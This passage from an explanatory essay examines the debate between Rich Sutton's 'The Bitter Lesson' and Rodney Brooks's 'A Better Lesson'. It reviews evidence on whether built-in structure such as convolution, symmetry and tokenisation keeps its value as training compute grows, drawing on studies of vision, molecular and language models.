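# Rodney Brooks's "A Better Lesson" and the debate over scale and structure in AI

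## What Sutton argued and what Brooks replied

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton about a choice that anyone building an AI system has to make: how much of what people already know about a problem to write into the system, and how much to leave the system to work out by calculation. Sutton's answer was to leave nearly all of it to calculation. He published the essay on 13 March 2019. On 19 March the roboticist Rodney Brooks answered with *A Better Lesson* (2019), in which he said flatly that Sutton was wrong, and that AI's successes had taken a great deal of human work that Sutton had left out of the account. (Brooks also pointed out that his reply was seventy-six words shorter than Sutton's post.)

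Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error, using a numerical reward as feedback. In 2019 he worked at the University of Alberta and at DeepMind, Google's AI company. The Association for Computing Machinery (2025) later gave him and Andrew Barto the Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for their foundational work on reinforcement learning.

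Brooks directed MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and co-founded iRobot, the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Long before his 2019 reply to Sutton, he made his name attacking old-style AI, in which programmers wrote facts and rules into the machine by hand. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) he criticized the idea that intelligence is a central reasoner manipulating symbols, fed by a perception system that describes the world as a list of named objects. He argued that no such description suits every purpose. A monkey needs to know about boxes and what is above what to reach some bananas, but it needs different information to decide whether they are rotten. Brooks proposed dropping the internal description. "The world is its own best model", he wrote, because it is always up to date and complete, and a robot need only sense it in the right way and often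 enough.

Brooks's robots ran on stacked layers of simple behaviours, each linking sensors to motors. On a robot named Allen, one layer avoided obstacles, another made the robot wander, and a third steered it towards distant places. A more ambitious robot, Herbert, roamed an office area and took empty soda cans from people's desks. The behaviours controlling Herbert's arm monitored the wheels and began to reach once the wheels had stopped, with no internal signal that a can was ready to pick up.

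So Brooks and Sutton had once opposed much the same approach, in which researchers write a model of the world by hand. But people designed every one of those layers, and Brooks listed building new behaviours automatically among the problems still to solve. He was also proud of how little computation the robots needed. The whole control program for Tom and Jerry, a pair of modified toy cars, fitted on one chip of 256 logic gates. After years of making robots work within such limits, he was likely to read an essay praising massive computation with concern for how much it used.

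### Sutton's case

Sutton's argument begins with Moore's law. Strictly, this is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but Sutton uses it more loosely to mean the exponential fall in the cost of a unit of computation. Over the few years of a research project, the available computing power looks more or less fixed, so the obvious way to improve a program is to put more knowledge into it. Over a slightly longer period, massively more computation becomes available, and the methods that gain most are those that can make use of it.

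Sutton allows that building in human knowledge and relying on general methods need not conflict, but he thinks that in practice they usually do. Time spent on one is time taken from the other, and researchers grow attached to the approach they have invested in. Systems full of human knowledge also tend to be complicated in ways that make general methods harder to apply to them.

He then goes through four fields. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by massive, deep search, examining enormous numbers of possible continuations. Most computer-chess researchers had been working on methods based on human understanding of the game, and they complained that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played. Go followed the same course about twenty years later. Researchers had put huge effort into avoiding search, but that effort proved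 irrelevant or worse once others applied search at scale, together with self-play, in which a program learns to estimate how good each position is by playing against itself.

Sutton's example from speech recognition is a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states and estimate from data how probable each sound is in each state. The statistical entrants won, and deep learning (neural networks with many layers) later used even less human knowledge and more computation. In computer vision, early programs looked for edges, simple solid shapes, or SIFT features (a hand-designed way of describing small patches of an image), but deep networks replaced all of these methods.

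Sutton sees the same pattern in each of these cases. Researchers try to build knowledge into their systems, which always helps in the short term and is personally satisfying. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even hinders further advances. A breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach, scaling up search and learning. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because the researchers who need to learn it have just seen their favourite approach lose.

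Sutton argues that more computing power helps, and also that built-in knowledge becomes an obstacle. He therefore advises researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. The contents of minds are endlessly complex, he writes, and researchers should build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture that complexity. He wants machines that can discover things as people do, and he thinks that building in our discoveries only makes it harder to see how discovering works.

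The chess example supports Sutton less clearly than he suggests. In *Reflections on "The Bitter Lesson"*, Michael Nielsen (2021), a writer on science and computing, pointed out that Deep Blue, the 1997 program, examined roughly 200 million positions a second at its peak but judged them by some 8,000 features, many of which relied on deep knowledge of chess. Experts had derived many of these features by studying games that its predecessors lost. One feature, which assessed a rook's value when it was blocked by a pawn that might soon capture, was critical in the second game of its 1997 match. Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid, and that seems right. AlphaZero, the later DeepMind program that taught itself chess from only the rules, fits Sutton's account far better. Together, the two programs support the bitter lesson over twenty years but somewhat undercut it for 1997. Nielsen guesses, though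 he admits he has no evidence, that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of that year.

### What a convolution builds in

Sutton concedes that modern vision networks have some built-in structure, but he says they use only "convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Much of his dispute with Brooks is about how much structure that amounts to.

Any system that learns from examples has to generalise beyond them, and the examples alone never determine how. It therefore needs a preference for some ways of generalising over others before it sees any data, which researchers call an inductive bias. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) defines the term as the assumptions a learning algorithm uses to form hypotheses about the whole problem, including cases it has never observed.

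A neural network is a stack of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until the network's output matches the examples. In the plainest design, the fully connected layer, every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. According to *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018), such a layer has a very weak inductive bias, since any input may affect any output. This design is wasteful for images. The textbook chapter *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* calculates that, for a grey photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, a single layer of 1,000 units needs 10⁶ × 10³ = 10⁹ (one billion) weights. The network also has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. According to lecture notes from Princeton University, it has no built-in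 way to recognise an object as the same one when it appears in a new place, and must learn to do so from vast amounts of data.

A convolutional neural network (CNN) avoids this by applying the same small filter at every position. For example, a row of six pixels with brightness 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8 has a dark area followed by a bright one. A filter with two weights, −1 and +1, subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. Sliding it along the row gives 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, where the 6 marks the edge. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 2, 2, 2, 2, 8, 8 and the filter gives 0, 0, 0, 6, 0. If the next layer keeps only the largest value, it gets 6 both times, so it detects the edge in either position. A fully connected layer from six pixels to five outputs would have thirty weights instead of two, and it would have to learn about edges separately at each position.

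The design of a convolutional neural network (CNN) assumes that nearby pixels matter most to one another (locality) and that whatever is worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere. Recognising an object in the same way wherever it appears is called translation invariance. (Textbooks reserve "equivariance" for the intermediate stage, where the response moves with the object.) People once chose the filter's weights by hand, but, as the textbook chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* notes, networks now mostly learn them from data. Either side of the argument can claim CNNs as a success, because a person decides that all positions will share a filter and the network learns from data what the filter detects. The example is still awkward for Sutton, because translation invariance is a symmetry of space, and he names both space and symmetries among the things that researchers should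 not build in.

### Brooks's six objections

Brooks grants that Sutton's examples are good. He also reports that at a two-day deep learning workshop at the National Academy of Science the week before, designing structure to suit the task was much more popular than leaving everything to learning. He then gives a numbered list of objections.

1. Convolution is itself human design. Image labelling is one of deep learning's most celebrated successes, and it relies on CNNs, whose front end people designed precisely to deal with translation invariance. Making a network learn that as well would be pedantic in the extreme, Brooks says, and would raise the computing cost of learning by many orders of magnitude.

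2. CNNs suffer from the lack of other built-in abilities, such as colour constancy, the ability to see a surface as the same colour under changing light. Brooks blames this lack for a well-known error in which a CNN trained for self-driving took a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs white, but the relation between the colour of a pixel and the colour of an object is too complex for tens of millions of training images to reveal. Preparing and labelling much larger training sets for the purpose would, he argues, build knowledge in just as surely as adding a colour stage by hand.

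3. For most machine learning problems a person has to design a particular network architecture and a particular training regime before learning will go well. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to describe the result as AI succeeding without people, since they have poured their intelligence into the algorithms in a different place and form.

4. People do not need massive data sets. A human being may learn from a handful of examples what a network learns from billions, so something is missing from the method. The computation is also so expensive that only very large companies can pay for it, which shuts out individuals and even large university departments, and training has begun to leave a noticeable carbon footprint.

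5. Moore's law is slowing. Some computer architects, Brooks reports, see the doubling time for computation on a single chip going from one year to twenty. Around 2006 chips also stopped following Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors use proportionally less power, so machines that perform better now draw more electricity. Brooks puts the computers in a self-driving car at about 2,500 watts and a human brain at 20, and says that many small robots cannot afford to run trained networks at all, let alone train them.

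6. Chip designers are responding with special-purpose chips for running trained networks. To save power they must commit the hardware to a particular network structure, so that each new kind of problem calls for new hardware. They must also work out which shortcuts leave the results unchanged, which is one more job for human intelligence.

Brooks's "better lesson" is that solutions should be judged by their total cost, and that every solution so far has required substantial human ingenuity. He calls it "a terribly myopic view of the world" to celebrate a saving in one sort of ingenuity while ignoring a method's carbon emissions and the other places where it requires ingenuity. The principle is hard to dispute, but it is incomplete as a method because Brooks does not explain how to add together engineers' time, electricity and the price of a training run, which are measured in different units.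 He also does not say whether the whole cost of a design should be charged to the first problem it solves or spread over all the later ones.

### Where the two arguments fail to meet

Sutton and Brooks could both be right about much of this, because Sutton's claim is about what wins "ultimately" and Brooks's is about what AI has needed "so far". Nielsen objects that Sutton's "ultimately" might mean five years, or twenty, or a hundred, which is little help to someone choosing a method today. Sebastian Ruder (2019) made a related point in *The Bitter Lesson, How to Write X, ML Events in 2019*. He agreed that deep learning owed much of its success to scale, but said that built-in assumptions like those of CNNs bring large benefits where data are scarce, and that data are scarce in most real-world applications.

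Sutton and Brooks also mean different things by human input. Sutton objects to building in knowledge of a domain, such as pawns, phonemes or the shape of the vocal tract. Brooks counts human effort of every kind, including labelling pictures and laying out chips. Sutton never claims that people drop out of the process, since someone has to invent the meta-methods. The objection about architecture therefore weakens his argument only to the extent that each problem needs its own design, which Brooks says was true of most problems in 2019. If one design worked for images, speech and text, it would look much more like a meta-method, though Brooks would still count the work of preparing the data. The Oxford researcher Shimon Whiteson, quoted in the newsletter Dynamically Typed (*A Turing Award for deep learning, and a bitter lesson*, 2019), went further than Brooks. He saw the history of AI as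 a success in building knowledge in. In his account, researchers tried many ideas and threw away the 99% that failed, and the surviving 1%, including convolution, mattered as much as computing power.

Sutton and Brooks come closest to contradicting each other over the resources AI needs. Sutton does count human effort (he calls the attempts to hand-build knowledge a colossal waste of researchers' time), but he expects computation to keep getting cheaper, while Brooks expects it to become a burden. Sutton is considering the price of a unit of computation wherever it runs, though, and Brooks is considering how much computation fits on one chip and how much a robot can power. Brooks does not take up chess, Go or speech, and most of his concrete examples involve cameras, cars and robots.

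Four days after Brooks's post, Katherine Bailey (2019) argued in *The Wrong Classroom* that the quarrel came from confusing a metric with a goal. As she understood the history, researchers had taken up chess because they believed that a machine could master it only by thinking as people do, so once search had won, they learned little about intelligence from the victory. She accepted that the metric and the goal coincide in vision and speech recognition, so her objection does not apply to half of Sutton's examples. Two years later, Nielsen thought that hybrids often did better than either pure approach, and that the bitter lesson was a heuristic to keep in mind while testing each case by experiment. The first reader to comment under Brooks's post had already declared that "Rod and Rich are both right". Filters learned from large data sets had beaten hand-designed ones such as SIFT, the reader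 wrote, but the field still needed better ways to build knowledge into the structure of a network. This required constraints that rule out wrong solutions without ruling out correct ones, and it was "not at all obvious how to do that".

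## Does built-in structure keep its value as computation grows?

Brooks's first two objections concern structure that people build into a network: convolution, which CNNs have, and colour constancy, which they lack. Brooks thinks it is wasteful to make a network learn such things and risky to leave them out. If Sutton is right, any advantage they bring is temporary. Both claims are about how a system's error falls with more training compute (the total number of calculations used to train it), so a simple curve is a useful starting point.

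### Three things structure can do

In many experiments, error falls with compute roughly like this:

error = E + k·C^(−a)

C is training compute, and E is the error that remains no matter how much compute is used. The number k sets how far above E the curve starts, and a sets how steeply it falls.

A correct assumption may spare the network a fixed share of the learning, which lowers k and saves the same multiple of compute at every scale. If the assumption makes the whole problem easier, a rises and the saving grows with scale. A wrong assumption can keep the network from ever reaching the right answer, and E rises. The error then levels off while methods with less built-in structure keep improving, as Sutton describes.

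To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a plain method has E = 1, k = 80 and a = 1/3, with error in per cent.

| Training compute | Plain method | Lower k (8) | Higher a (1/2) | Lower k (8), higher E (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 9 | 81 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 5.1 |

The method with the lower k reaches 9% error with one unit of compute, and the plain method needs 1,000 units to do the same. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024). If compute doubles every two years, the plain method matches the structured method's present result in 20 years. At one doubling every twenty years, the slow rate that Brooks reported for a single chip, it takes 200 years. At two doublings a year, it takes five. (A laboratory can also buy more chips, so the single-chip rate is too pessimistic for large training runs.)

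Even after matching the structured method's current result, the plain method can still be behind. By the time it reaches 9% error, the structured method can also use 1,000 units, and its error is 1.8%. With a lower k and the same floor, the structured method always stays ahead. But the gap shrinks from 72 percentage points to 7.2 and then to 0.7, and at some point the advantage may no longer be worth an engineer's time. Structure can therefore lose most of its practical value even if the structured method always does better with equal computation. The plain method overtakes the structured one only in the last column, at about 5,800 units.

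### Images

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, contains no convolution. For images, it cuts the picture into patches and learns from data how much each patch should influence the others. The vision transformer, which a Google team introduced in 2020, did slightly worse than comparable CNNs after training on the roughly 1.3 million pictures in ImageNet, but better after training on about 300 million, which looked like another example of the bitter lesson. CNNs had not reached a plateau, however. In 2023, a Google DeepMind team trained them with similarly large amounts of computation and found that they performed about as well as vision transformers.

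Convolution could still raise E for some images. Walton (2025), in *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper*, gives the example of a QR code, where neighbouring pixels do not help to predict one another, so the assumption of locality, which suits photographs, fails. A transformer can give less weight to how close pixels are. For a CNN, the assumption is probably more of a handicap than a hard limit, since its later layers can combine distant parts of an image.

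Brooks predicted that making a network learn translation invariance would increase the computation needed by "many orders of magnitude". Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, ran a related test on three-dimensional shapes. They trained a very small transformer to classify shapes from lists of points, using data augmentation, which means training it on altered copies of each shape. A few copies were enough for it to handle shifts and changes of size. Rotations took more copies, and combinations of these changes were harder still. Changes that distort angles, such as stretching, remained difficult even with many copies. The network also handled some changes larger than any in its training, though it had the most difficulty with large shifts.

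The transformer's arithmetic partly explains this. It uses a score, xᵢᵀBxⱼ, to set how much one point influences another, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the points' coordinates and B is a table of learned numbers. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to the dot product of the two points, which stays the same when both rotate together. Training therefore only has to bring B close enough to this form. Once the researchers had trained the network with sixteen rotated copies of each shape, rotating new shapes hardly changed its scores.

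So a network can learn some symmetries with little computation, which counts against Brooks's prediction. But the experiment used tiny networks and coordinates rather than pixels, so it does not show how much computation his own example would take. The researchers also chose which changes to show the network, so their knowledge of symmetry still entered through the data.

### Molecules and colliding objects

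Molecules allow a cleaner test than photographs because their symmetries are exact. When a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A designer can build this rule into a network or let the network learn it. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, had the symmetry built in. As Santos-Escriche and colleagues note, AlphaFold 3 replaced it with data augmentation, and many other projects followed.

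That shows what researchers prefer, but not which approach does better at equal compute. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* They simulated 400,000 scenes in which three to ten solid objects moved and collided, and trained networks to predict where the objects would be a moment later. One was a standard transformer, and the other was a similar transformer with rotations, reflections and shifts built in. The researchers varied compute a thousandfold, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ calculations.

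Across this range, the symmetric network had about half the error of the standard one. The fitted exponents were 0.236 for the symmetric network and 0.268 for the standard one, which are compatible given the uncertainty. This is a lower k, a fixed saving. On the fitted curve, the standard transformer needs about 13 times as much compute to halve its error, so the structure was worth roughly one order of magnitude. (Taken literally, the two curves would cross at around 10²⁷ calculations, but that is a hundred million times beyond the largest experiment and far too long an extrapolation to rely on.)

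Even this saving may be smaller in practice, because Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical calculations, not training time. They found that two networks with the same count could differ in training time by as much as a factor of ten, and their symmetric network ran less efficiently on existing hardware. Its advantage was much larger when data were scarce, but data augmentation closed that gap if the standard network trained on the same examples thousands of times.

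Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, report results more favourable to Brooks. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular samples to predict energies and forces. Changing the architecture changed the exponent, which determines how fast error falls as compute grows, as well as the constant that multiplies the error. The common view, they write, is that it changes only the constant. The exponent was 0.14 for a network with no built-in rotational symmetry, 0.17 and 0.26 for two intermediate designs, and 0.40 for the one with the most detailed treatment of symmetry. To halve its error, the plain network would need about 130 times as much compute, and the most symmetric one less than six times as much. The most symmetric network's lead therefore grows with compute, as in the table's fourth column.

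Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried penalising the plain network whenever it broke the symmetry, but its exponent with respect to compute stayed the same. Data augmentation did not close the gap either. However, the four networks differed in more than symmetry, and the plain one got worse with added layers, while the symmetric ones kept improving up to 12 to 16 layers. The researchers also left out standard transformers because they became unstable at larger sizes. The plain network may therefore have been a weak example of a design without built-in symmetry. But increasing the geometric detail within the most symmetric design also steepened its curve, and that comparison is much fairer.

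Three papers from 2026 give mixed evidence on whether building in symmetry helps. *Zatom-1* describes a model for molecules and materials without built-in symmetry. It notes in an appendix that opinion in the field had turned against built-in symmetry, but reports that a version with built-in rotational symmetry learned faster and scored higher on molecular tasks. In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues report that models without built-in symmetry often perform competitively and can learn the symmetry to high accuracy with simple data augmentation. In *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, a transformer-based network called PET, which also lacks built-in symmetry, matched or beat published reference models on several molecular properties while needing less computation to run. It could also fit two to fourteen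 times as many atoms on one graphics chip as the symmetric models.

The PET result is awkward for Brooks because he judges methods by total cost. A network with built-in symmetry may learn more from each calculation and still have a higher total cost if it runs slowly or uses too much memory. But none of this supports Sutton's stronger claim that built-in knowledge becomes an obstacle to accuracy. In both studies that traced error curves at matched compute, the symmetric network had lower error throughout the range tested. The disagreement is over whether its lead is fixed or growing, and how much of it remains on real hardware.

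### Language models

A molecule's symmetries are about as safe an assumption as a designer could make. Human ideas about how to reason are much less certain, and here the evidence looks better for Sutton. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained two language models to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, without human-written worked solutions. One had 104 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and the other a trillion. The smaller model set out its reasoning clearly and checked its own work only when the researchers added a hand-designed reward. The larger one did both without that reward.

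Here, a human contribution stopped being useful as the model grew. The evidence is a brief statement, however, and the researchers give no figures for either model with and without the reward. They also do not report that keeping the reward would have harmed the larger model, so the case shows only that the knowledge became redundant, not that it became a hindrance.

Training still included some hand-designed help at both model sizes. The model received a separate reward throughout for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. When the researchers tested a looser format rule on the smaller model, the model added endless garbled text after its answers. They also penalized the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself, and without this penalty the smaller model's training collapsed.

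Scale clearly helped with the mathematics. The larger model scored 89% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, after 3,600 training steps, while the smaller one scored 72% after 5,200. But the larger model used about eight and a half times as many parameters for each piece of text, so the two were not compared at equal compute.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, found that specialised structure improved language models. They changed the activation function, the curve that a unit applies to its total input before passing on the result. Designers normally use one standard curve whatever the text. Teney and colleagues used a first round of training to find curves suited to a particular kind of text, then froze those curves and trained new models from scratch with them. Only 128 numbers carried over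 from the first round. Across more than 6,000 models, the tuned curves improved results on all seven data sets, which included ordinary prose, computer code and mathematics. Curves tuned for mathematics did worse than standard ones on prose.

The models had only 40 to 120 million parameters, and the larger Ring-Zero model was more than 8,000 times the size of the biggest one. On one set of mathematics questions, the gain was 0.8 percentage points with four layers and 1.3 with twelve, so it did not vanish with that modest growth. Teney and colleagues say it is an open question whether the gain would survive at full scale. Sutton could also cite the result as support for his view, since a general learning procedure found the useful bias without anyone specifying how mathematics differs from prose.

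More compute also helps less when a system has to wait for real-world results to learn whether it was right. In *The FIL Hypothesis*, Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026) argue that built-in knowledge will matter most in such cases. If each check takes an hour, a million checks in a row take 114 years. Running checks in parallel helps, but some experiments are too expensive to repeat so often. Suppose a system's guesses succeed one time in a thousand. With 1,000 checks, it has a 63% chance of at least one success, but with 20 checks, only 2%. If expert knowledge makes each guess ten times as likely to succeed, the chance with 20 checks rises to 18%.

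Rozanov and colleagues tested the idea on writing programs for graphics chips. They split the task into stages that a human programmer would recognise (make the program run, then make it correct, then make it fast), and this beat the methods they compared it with. But checking a program takes only minutes, so the test is weak evidence about chemistry experiments that last weeks. The argument itself seems sound, and it supports Brooks by identifying a kind of problem where faster computers would not soon make human knowledge redundant.

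### The taped stop sign

Brooks's second objection relied on a stop sign that a network misclassified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. He had already used the example in 2018 in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, where he described a picture of Senator Tom Carper holding up the altered sign at a Senate hearing on self-driving vehicles on 13 June that year. The alterations were pieces of black and white tape, and Brooks observed that anyone who squints can just make out a 4 and a 5.

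He blamed the error on the lack of colour constancy. To show how strongly people correct for lighting without noticing, he used a picture by Ted Adelson of MIT. Two squares of a chequerboard are the same grey, but one looks black and the other, in shadow, looks white. Brooks argued that a network gets little help in learning this correction because training images are not labelled with the true colour of each small patch.

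The sign is weaker evidence than it seems, because security researchers placed the tape deliberately to fool a particular road-sign classifier. A network with colour constancy might have resisted that pattern, but an attacker who knew about the colour stage could have looked for another one. Although the example shows that a network can ignore a cue any driver would use, it does not show that building in the cue would have solved the problem.

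Automated driving has also improved since 2018. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks remarked in passing that people had come to expect human-level city driving from robotaxis. The 2018 error is therefore a poor guide to what whole driving systems can do, though we can't tell from this whether tape can still fool a camera-based network.

Brooks made a larger concession in the same essay, writing that leaving as much as possible to learning had been critical to the success of image labelling. He said researchers had to get rid of the notions of line finding, shape, shading and colour constancy. In 2019 he had called the lack of colour constancy a serious weakness of CNNs. The two positions are compatible, since a method can do well on most photographs and still fail on a taped sign because it lacks one of the notions researchers dropped. Brooks acknowledged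 that Sutton's advice had worked for image labelling, but he maintained his first objection, that the convolutional front end was human design.

### Brooks in November 2026

Brooks (2026) warns in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* that current machine learning "may run out of steam". He grants that neural networks and reinforcement learning are having "tremendous success after success", but he compares them with steam power. People first used steam at scale in 1712, to pump water out of mines, and it then transformed factories, trains and ships. By about 1900 it was no longer the best answer to new problems, and it was never right for aeroplanes or rockets.

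This argument differs from the one Brooks made in 2019. It no longer depends on any particular piece of built-in structure beating learning at equal compute, only on today's methods eventually reaching a limit. Sutton could accept much of that, because his lesson recommends search and learning in general and would still hold if a better learning method replaced neural networks. Brooks also allows that progress may need something other than machine learning, which would count against Sutton. He does not predict when the limit will come ("We do not know", he writes), but he wants researchers to start on successors now because he thinks new technologies take decades to become practical.

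## Does learning remove human design work or move it?

A network with no built-in symmetry can learn one from altered copies of its training examples, but a person still decides how to alter them. Brooks thinks people still make decisions like this throughout machine learning. In 2019 he called it "sleight of hand" to credit a success to learning when people had designed the network and its training regime. Whether this weakens Sutton's argument depends on what people still contribute. An engineer who tells the system how the human ear divides up frequencies adds knowledge of speech, while one who chooses how far the weights should move at each training step adds no knowledge of speech or pictures.

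### What happens before learning starts

Brooks returned to this criticism in his September 2025 essay on humanoid robots. End-to-end learning means training one system to go from input to output, with no hand-designed steps between. Its three great successes are speech recognition, image labelling and language models, but Brooks argues that none of them is really end-to-end, because people choose what the "ends" are. Before learning starts, the raw data in each passes through a front end, which is processing designed by people. He also makes the bolder claim that all three front ends directly simulate parts of human physiology.

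To process speech, a computer measures the microphone's signal perhaps 16,000 times a second. A learning system could use those numbers directly, but Brooks says that in practice engineers first boost the high frequencies, which matter for consonants, and cut the signal into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds, or 400 measurements each. A Fourier transform then calculates how much of each frequency a frame contains, and further steps group the frequencies into bands. Much of this processing comes from telephone engineers, who had to find out how far they could compress a voice before the listener stopped understanding it.

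The Fourier transform is a general tool that works on any signal. But the boost for consonants is knowledge about speech, and so are the mel bands that many systems use, which copy the ear's finer discrimination at low pitches. Sutton would have to count these as domain knowledge. They are not indispensable, though. Facebook's wav2vec 2.0, from 2020, takes the raw waveform and learns its own first stage. (That stage is a stack of convolutions running along time, so Brooks could still object to it.)

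A camera delivers its pixels as one long stream, or three for colour. Software puts them back into a grid, so that neighbours in the scene are neighbours in the data, and a CNN applies the same filters across the grid. Brooks traces the CNN through Kunihiko Fukushima's work of the 1970s to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys, and calls it a very detailed replication of parts of the brain. The history is right, but the description seems too strong, since a convolution only repeats the same small sum across a picture. Brooks himself points out that the eye sees sharply only near the centre and has to keep moving, while a CNN works at full resolution everywhere. A network can also learn without the grid. In 2024 researchers at Meta and the University of Amsterdam gave a transformer individual pixels with no information about which ones were neighbours,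 and it still learned to label small images well.

Brooks's case is weakest for language models. These models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words such as "run" and "ing". An English vocabulary has about 50,000 of them. A common way to build the vocabulary is to start with single characters and repeatedly join the most frequent neighbouring pair, so "i" and "n" become "in", then "in" and "g" become "ing". The model then turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that places it near tokens with similar uses. The list had 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 in GPT-3.

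Brooks grants that a program picks the tokens from statistics, and that the categories in the embeddings come from data rather than people. In GPT-style models, the network learns the embeddings along with all its other weights, although Brooks describes them as the product of a separate exercise before the main training. People contribute the idea of splitting text into tokens and the length of the token list, which they choose to fit their computing budget. Neither contribution comes close to simulating human physiology. Language models can also work without tokens. Meta's Byte Latent Transformer, from December 2024, reads raw bytes, the numbers in which a computer stores text, and groups them by how hard the next one is to predict. At sizes up to eight billion parameters, it matched a token-based model trained with the same amount of computation.

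So most of the human design Brooks found in the front ends is either a general tool or something a network can learn. His point about architecture is harder to dismiss. In an aside, he rightly calls the transformer a massive amount of human engineering. But engineers now use much the same design for text, pictures and sound, as one would expect of a meta-method.

### The knowledge in the text

Sutton does not claim language models as evidence for the bitter lesson, though they might seem to be his best. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he called it "an interesting question" whether they are a case of it. They use massive computation, he said, but they are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from experience to perform much better and scale much further. If they do, language models will be another example of a method that relied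 on human knowledge and was outperformed.

Sutton uses "experience" to mean acting, seeing what follows and adjusting. A program that learns this way can check its predictions against events and learn from rewards which actions were good. Sutton argued that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen. He said it has no goal in the world and does not learn when a conversation takes an unexpected turn. Patel objected, without persuading Sutton, that models do change course within a problem, for example by recognizing that an approach to a piece of mathematics has failed and starting again.

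Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a trial of a modest version of the continual learning that Sutton wants. Each model practises ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, making five attempts at each. The model then faces ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it wrote. The notes may improve its next attempt, but its weights don't change, so this is still some way from what Sutton has in mind.

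Brooks and Sutton now agree on more than they did in 2019, since both think people supplied much of what makes language models work. Brooks concludes that AI will keep needing people, while Sutton concludes that something else will overtake language models.

Anna Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, explains how so many readers came to see language models as a victory for computation. She separates a "hard" reading of Sutton's essay, that scale is all you need, from a "soft" one, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation. She argues that even the soft reading has a loophole, because Sutton was writing about the knowledge of the researchers who build a system and left out the knowledge in its training data. This makes no difference in chess or Go, where a program can generate as many games as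 it needs and select which positions to learn from, and every result is equally reliable. Language models, however, learn from texts that people had to write, and the quality of a text depends on why its author wrote it.

Rogers also thinks that researchers bring their choices back in when they select data. Laboratories now run "data ablations", in which they select training text by how much it improves scores on chosen benchmarks. She compares this to old-fashioned AI, where a programmer wrote hundreds of patterns by hand, except that the laboratory now collects hundreds of examples of each pattern. Almost any large sample of text contains the common patterns but not the rare ones, and nobody has a list of the ones that are missing. She doesn't think text written by other models helps much. In the slides for her talk, she says that a model can learn the form of a summary from such text,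 but that the facts have to keep coming from people.

This is convincing for law, customs, current events and the way people speak, which keep changing and which nobody can work out from first principles. It is much less convincing for mathematics and programming, where a machine can check whether an answer is right. A model can then generate its own attempts and learn from the ones that pass, much as a Go program does.

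Patel gave Sutton roughly this reply. Imitating people gives a model reasonable ways to approach a problem, so it gets some answers right, and reinforcement learning can build on those. A program that typed at random would almost never solve an algebra problem and would have nothing to learn from. OpenMined's *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* similarly argues that a system that inherited nothing from people would have to repeat much of the computation done by evolution and culture.

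Sutton accepted that starting from human knowledge need not be bad, but said that in practice it always had been, because researchers get locked into it. Go supports him, since DeepMind's AlphaGo began by imitating human games and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, became stronger without them. But Go is the kind of problem for which, as Rogers says, the data are free. In the interview Sutton offered past cases and, by his own account, some speculation about the cause. That is weak evidence for ruling out a combination of human knowledge and trial-and-error learning that is working. The roboticist Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, writes that reinforcement learning now takes most of the computation used to train language models. Human text has become a starting point, as Patel said it would, for a growing amount of the trial-and-error learning that Sutton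 would prefer.

### Who writes the exercises

Learning by trial and error requires tasks to try, and people build most of them. Part of Vedder's history of language models describes this work. At first, laboratories trained models on whatever they could collect from the web, much of it menus, cookie notices and error messages. Filtering cut one widely used collection from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes. Laboratories then bought examples of good answers from companies such as Scale AI and Surge, which employed educated English speakers to write them. Finding and checking enough of these writers became the main obstacle to further progress.

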